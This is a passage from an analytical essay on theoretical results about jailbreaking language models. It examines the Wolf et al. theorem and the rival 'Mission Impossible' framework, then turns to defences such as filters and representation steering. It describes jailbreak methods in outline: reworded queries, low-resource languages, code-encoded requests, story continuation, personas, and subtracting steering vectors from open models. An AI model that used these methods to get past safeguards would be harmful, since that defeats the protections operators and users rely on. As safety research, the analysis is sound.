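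The best reason to think that real jailbreaks are easier to find than passwords comes from outside the mathematics. The internet is full of the kind of text that a rude or bigoted component would write, and most people could write some themselves. Anyone with access to the same model can also copy a prompt that works, whereas a password usually opens one account. But a developer might train a model so that ordinary hostile text no longer triggers bad behavior and only strange, specific prompts do. Theorem 1 would still hold if the bad component survived, but the model would be much safer.

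Replying to the commenter who had cited the paper, Andréoletti counted it and jailbreaking as strong evidence against the view that training can make a well-behaved persona dominant "even against realistic adversarial inputs". The word "realistic" makes this a claim about how much work it takes to find such inputs. Successful jailbreaks support Andréoletti's position. The theorem adds a reason why a persona's dominance before any prompt may offer little protection, but only if a badly behaved persona persists, and it gives no estimate of the work needed to find a prompt that brings that persona out.

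The effort needed to jailbreak a model varies a good deal. Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's account of a two-month exercise in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with up to $15,000 on offer. None found a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. However, separate classifiers were guarding the model, and the theorem doesn't cover that defense. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) reported a much faster jailbreak in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*. A reader commented there that the vast majority of users could not have done it, because the attacker seemed to have needed many tricks and considerable experience.

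## How the paper is cited to explain why jailbreaks persist

In March 2026, the Hebrew University's record of the ICML paper by Wolf and colleagues listed four citations in Scopus, a large index of scholarly literature. The count is low partly because some authors cite the 2023 preprint and because Scopus picks up few citations made in preprints. Authors who use the paper to explain jailbreaks credit it with quite different results, and several leave out the conditions on those results.

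West and Aydin (2024), in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, come close to claiming that every imperfectly aligned model can be jailbroken. They write that "as long as an epsilon of misalignment remains", a long enough jailbreak prompt can amplify it arbitrarily. A commenter on *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* made much the same claim more bluntly. But Model A has no persistent bad component, so no prompt can amplify its misalignment.

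West and Aydin also cite the paper as theoretical and empirical evidence for a dilemma in which training a model closer to zero misalignment means it distinguishes good from bad more sharply and jailbreaks work better. This is Wolf and colleagues' conjecture that RLHF lowers α but raises β. In the earlier example, where log 1/α rose from 20 to 30, the guaranteed prompt gets shorter only if β grows by more than 42 percent. Nobody has shown that β keeps outpacing log 1/α without limit, as it would have to for the dilemma to hold all the way down to zero misalignment.

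In *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) read the paper as arguing that once a model has acquired harmful capabilities, it is "impossible to remove them from the model". Theorem 1 doesn't establish this, because it assumes that a bad component has survived training. If training brings α, the weight of that component, to zero, the theorem no longer applies. A softmax model still gives every possible output a nonzero probability, but that doesn't make harmful capabilities impossible to remove. A model trained only on cookbooks would give a working bomb design a nonzero probability, and nobody would say it had the capability to design a bomb.

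Spelda and Stritecky make a more hopeful argument. They model a chatbot's safe answers as something to learn, and ask how many mistakes the best possible learner would make in the worst case. Computer scientists have shown, under a standard hardness assumption, that no efficient algorithm can approximate this number in general. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that attackers who can't see the safe answers may be unable to break a model's alignment predictably. Their argument concerns how hard it is to find a jailbreak, which Theorem 1 leaves open, but it is a weak reassurance because an attacker only needs to find one mistake, not estimate how many the model will make.

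In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should teach values from the start of training instead of adding them afterwards. They cite the ICML version for the claim that ordinary training produces a "mixture of personas" and that the right context can call up any of them. Wolf and colleagues assume this mixture rather than prove it, and even their persona result of April 2023 covered only sufficiently distinctive personas.

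Aydin and colleagues cite the paper again when they suggest that, once ordinary alignment begins, "the window for deep, robust alignment may already have closed". Theorem 1 does not depend on when a model learns its values. Its three quantities describe the finished model, so a model that learned good values first would be just as exposed if it ended up with a persistent bad component. Their proposal to rewrite toxic sources does fit the reason Wolf and colleagues give for expecting a mixture of good and bad components. If the bad component comes from those sources, rewriting them is a sensible way to try to remove it.

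The most careful summary is by other theorists, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024). They write in *Mission Impossible* that the paper "assumes the decomposability of LLM output into a good and bad component" and shows that jailbreaking is possible in theory with a long enough input. They leave out the requirement that the bad component stay bad after every prompt, but they make clear that the result rests on an assumption. They also say that earlier theory treated models as generators of single sentences, which is partly right, since Wolf and colleagues score only the next sentence but make their mixture assumption about whole texts.

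### The rival account in *Mission Impossible*

Su and colleagues start from the observation that people usually jailbreak models by keeping the forbidden subject and changing the words around it. They split every prompt into a concept, such as "tutorial on making a cake", and a query, such as "Tell me how to", that asks the model to expand on the concept. They assume that the concept alone determines which answers are possible in the world the model learns from, while the query changes only how probable each one is. Each answer is a long passage rather than a sentence, and is either harmful or safe.

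Their first theorem limits how far an unaligned model's answers to harmful prompts can differ, on average, from the answers in the world it imitates. The measure is total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1 and is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of answers. The limit is the sum of the model's average error on its training prompts and an allowance for unseen prompts, divided by the share of training prompts that concern harmful subjects. If that sum is 0.01 and the share is 5 percent, the limit is 0.2, so the model must imitate harmful material fairly well. If the share is 0.5 percent, the limit is 2, which has no effect because the distance can't exceed 1.

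The second theorem has the heading "Jailbreak is unavoidable". It concerns a harmful concept to which the aligned model has n possible answers, h of them harmful. The model's behavior on one prompt is a list of n probabilities that add up to 1. Each list is a point in a geometric figure called a simplex, which is a triangle when n is 3. The harmful zone consists of the points where the harmful answers have a total probability of at least p. Su and colleagues want p to be very small, because an attacker who can keep asking needs only about 1/p attempts to get a harmful answer.

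Two assumptions do most of the work. One is that alignment leaves the harmful answers among the possible ones, however improbable it makes them. The other is that an attacker who rewords the query can move the model's point toward the harmful zone by a distance of up to ε. (This ε has nothing to do with the one in Theorem 1.) The probability that a jailbreak exists is then at least

1 − K(1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1)))

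where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and a is approximately (h − 1 − (n − 1)p)/√((n − 1)p(1 − p)). The probability is over the models that training might produce, not over prompts.

The factor 1 − Φ(...) estimates how much of the simplex is both safe and out of the attacker's reach. K is the highest density of trained models anywhere in that region, compared with an even spread over the whole simplex. The product of the two is an upper limit on the chance that training puts the model in that region.

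The safe region is tiny. With only ten possible answers, five of them harmful, and p at 1 percent, it contains about one point in 82 million even before the attacker does anything. Su and colleagues argue that real training data contain so many ways of giving a harmful answer that no hand-made set of safe answers can match them.

But developers train the model to land in the safe region rather than picking a point at random, and a single stock refusal can take 99.9 percent of the probability however many harmful answers there are. If training put the model beyond the attacker's reach 99.9 percent of the time, K would be so large that the probability of a jailbreak guaranteed by the theorem would be at most about 0.1 percent. Just before the theorem, Su and colleagues say that it holds if the trained models are "not concentrated in an extremely safe area". "Unavoidable" is therefore too strong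 for the result, much as "impossibility" is for Theorem 1.

The assumption about possible answers is also awkward, because a softmax model gives every answer some probability, so its list of possible answers is not limited. Su and colleagues deal with this by fixing the sampling settings in advance, and a method like nucleus sampling does shorten the list. But good training might then push every harmful answer off the list for an ordinary request, which they assume does not happen. In support, they cite experiments that drew harmful answers from aligned models by changing the sampling settings. Those experiments show that harmful answers were still possible under some settings, but not that they remain possible under the settings a developer has fixed.

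These assumptions let Su and colleagues do without a persistently bad component. Their framework covers a model that refuses a dangerous request in one wording, grants it in another and otherwise behaves well. It therefore fits much better than Theorem 1 when a jailbreaker wants a single harmful disclosure, as many do. It also treats Model A differently. If 1 percent of that model's answers to a harmful request are harmful and p is 1 percent, the model counts as jailbroken before anyone has tried to trick it.

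Su and colleagues have no equivalent of Wolf and colleagues' formula for prompt length. They assume the attacker's power as a parameter, ε, whereas Wolf and colleagues derive it from Bayes' rule. Su and colleagues suggest that ε might reflect the attacker's computing budget but offer no way to calculate it, so a developer can't use their theorem to work out whether a jailbreak would take a minute or a year to find.

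Su and colleagues also propose a remedy. RLHF normally penalizes a model for drifting from its earlier version, and because that version could give harmful answers, the penalty helps to keep those answers possible. For harmful prompts, they instead penalize drift from the answers the earlier version would give to a safer form of the request, such as one that opens with a reminder about ethical standards. They tested this with a common variant of RLHF. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the average success rate across direct requests and ten kinds of attack fell from 42 percent to 37 percent. On 100 requests from another set, AdvBench, it fell from 28 percent to 21 percent. The model's score on a test of helpfulness fell from 6.8 to 6.6. The safety gain is modest and the loss of helpfulness is small, and the idea would be worth trying even if the impossibility theorem were wrong.

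### Defenses outside the theorem

Citations of the paper also often omit its setting. Wolf and colleagues consider a frozen model that an attacker can influence only through prompts, but a deployed chatbot usually includes more than the model. A separate program may check the prompt before the model receives it or the answer before the user sees it. The operator may also watch for repeated attempts and close the account.

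Suppose a prompt drives a model to an average score of −1, so that every sentence it produces is bad, but a filter replaces 999 of every 1,000 bad sentences with a refusal. The user sees one bad sentence in 1,000 attempts, although the model is as misaligned as Theorem 1 allows. Best-of-n sampling, which Wolf and colleagues do cover, is a weaker defense because it must return one of the model's answers even when all of them are bad. Filters have limits too, since attackers can look for whatever they miss. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, 2026) prove under cryptographic assumptions that, for some models, no prompt filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones if it runs much faster than the model.

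Wolf and colleagues conclude that their results show the importance of methods that "control the model at inference time". They give the example of representation engineering, which steers a model by adding vectors to its internal activations. However, if those vectors depend only on the text so far, the steered model still assigns a probability to every possible next word. It therefore has a distribution over whole texts, as an ordinary model does, and the proof of Theorem 1 does not depend on how that distribution is produced. If the steered model still has a persistent bad component that meets the theorem's conditions, some prompt will misalign it. Steering may well remove or shrink that component, but better training might do the same.

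Steering also makes a model less helpful. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2025) studied how much helpfulness is lost in exchange for better behavior in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, a follow-up for a workshop at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. They found a regime in which representation engineering is efficient, and used experiments to chart where it stops being useful. Such a regime is expected on general mathematical grounds, because losses near a maximum grow with the square of the distance from it. If a model is already close to its best performance, halving a small amount of steering cuts the loss to a quarter but may only halve the improvement in the targeted behavior, so gentle steering can be worthwhile even where strong steering is not.

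Attackers with access to a model's internals can also use the method. West and Aydin point out that someone who has found the vector separating good behavior from bad can subtract it instead of adding it. They expect this to work better on well-aligned models, where the separation is cleaner. Anyone who downloads an open model has access to the internals, though users of the most popular commercial chatbots don't.

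### What persistent jailbreaks are evidence for

Jailbreaks have persisted. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (September 2026) still describes safety alignment as a substantial improvement that does not provide complete protection. The persistence of jailbreaks can't confirm Theorem 1, which follows from its assumptions regardless of how chatbots behave. At most, it could suggest that real models satisfy those assumptions, and only if jailbreaks are more likely to persist in models that satisfy them than in models that don't.

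Safety training that generalizes poorly would also produce jailbreaks. Developers teach a model to refuse using a limited range of requests, but its abilities come from a far larger range of text. The model can therefore understand a request in an unfamiliar form without having learned to refuse it. In their survey of attacks, Su and colleagues list this as one of two general modes of jailbreaking, using Wei and colleagues' term "mismatched generalization". The other is competing objectives, in which the model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse.

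The gap explains some findings in that survey better than the mixture does. Researchers found that harmful requests were more likely to succeed in languages with little training data. A plain translation contains no display of bad behavior, so it isn't obvious why it would shift weight toward an ill-behaved component. When requests were in code, smaller models were immune and GPT-4, the most capable model tested, was the most vulnerable. This fits the idea that a model must be able to understand a request before it can wrongly comply. The mixture could account for this result if β were larger in more capable models, but nothing in Theorem 1 predicts that.

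Other jailbreaks seem closer to what the theorem describes. In their conference slides, Wolf and colleagues give the example of a story in which one character has already agreed to another's dangerous request and the model has to continue. This prompt contains bad behavior for the model to continue, as do the prompts with malicious personas that ChatGPT users tried in 2023. But a model that had learned to continue stories consistently would also continue the bad behavior, without having any component that is bad after every prompt.

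The effort a jailbreak takes doesn't settle the matter either. Classifiers guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Anthropic's exercise, but even without them, nobody could say whether the attackers' failure was surprising, because nobody knows α or β for that model.

A model's behavior after a successful jailbreak would be more informative. An ill-behaved component has to remain bad on average whatever comes next, so a model that has shifted to one should also misbehave when the user changes the subject. If the model gives a forbidden answer and then helps politely with a tax form, a gap in its safety training is the better explanation.
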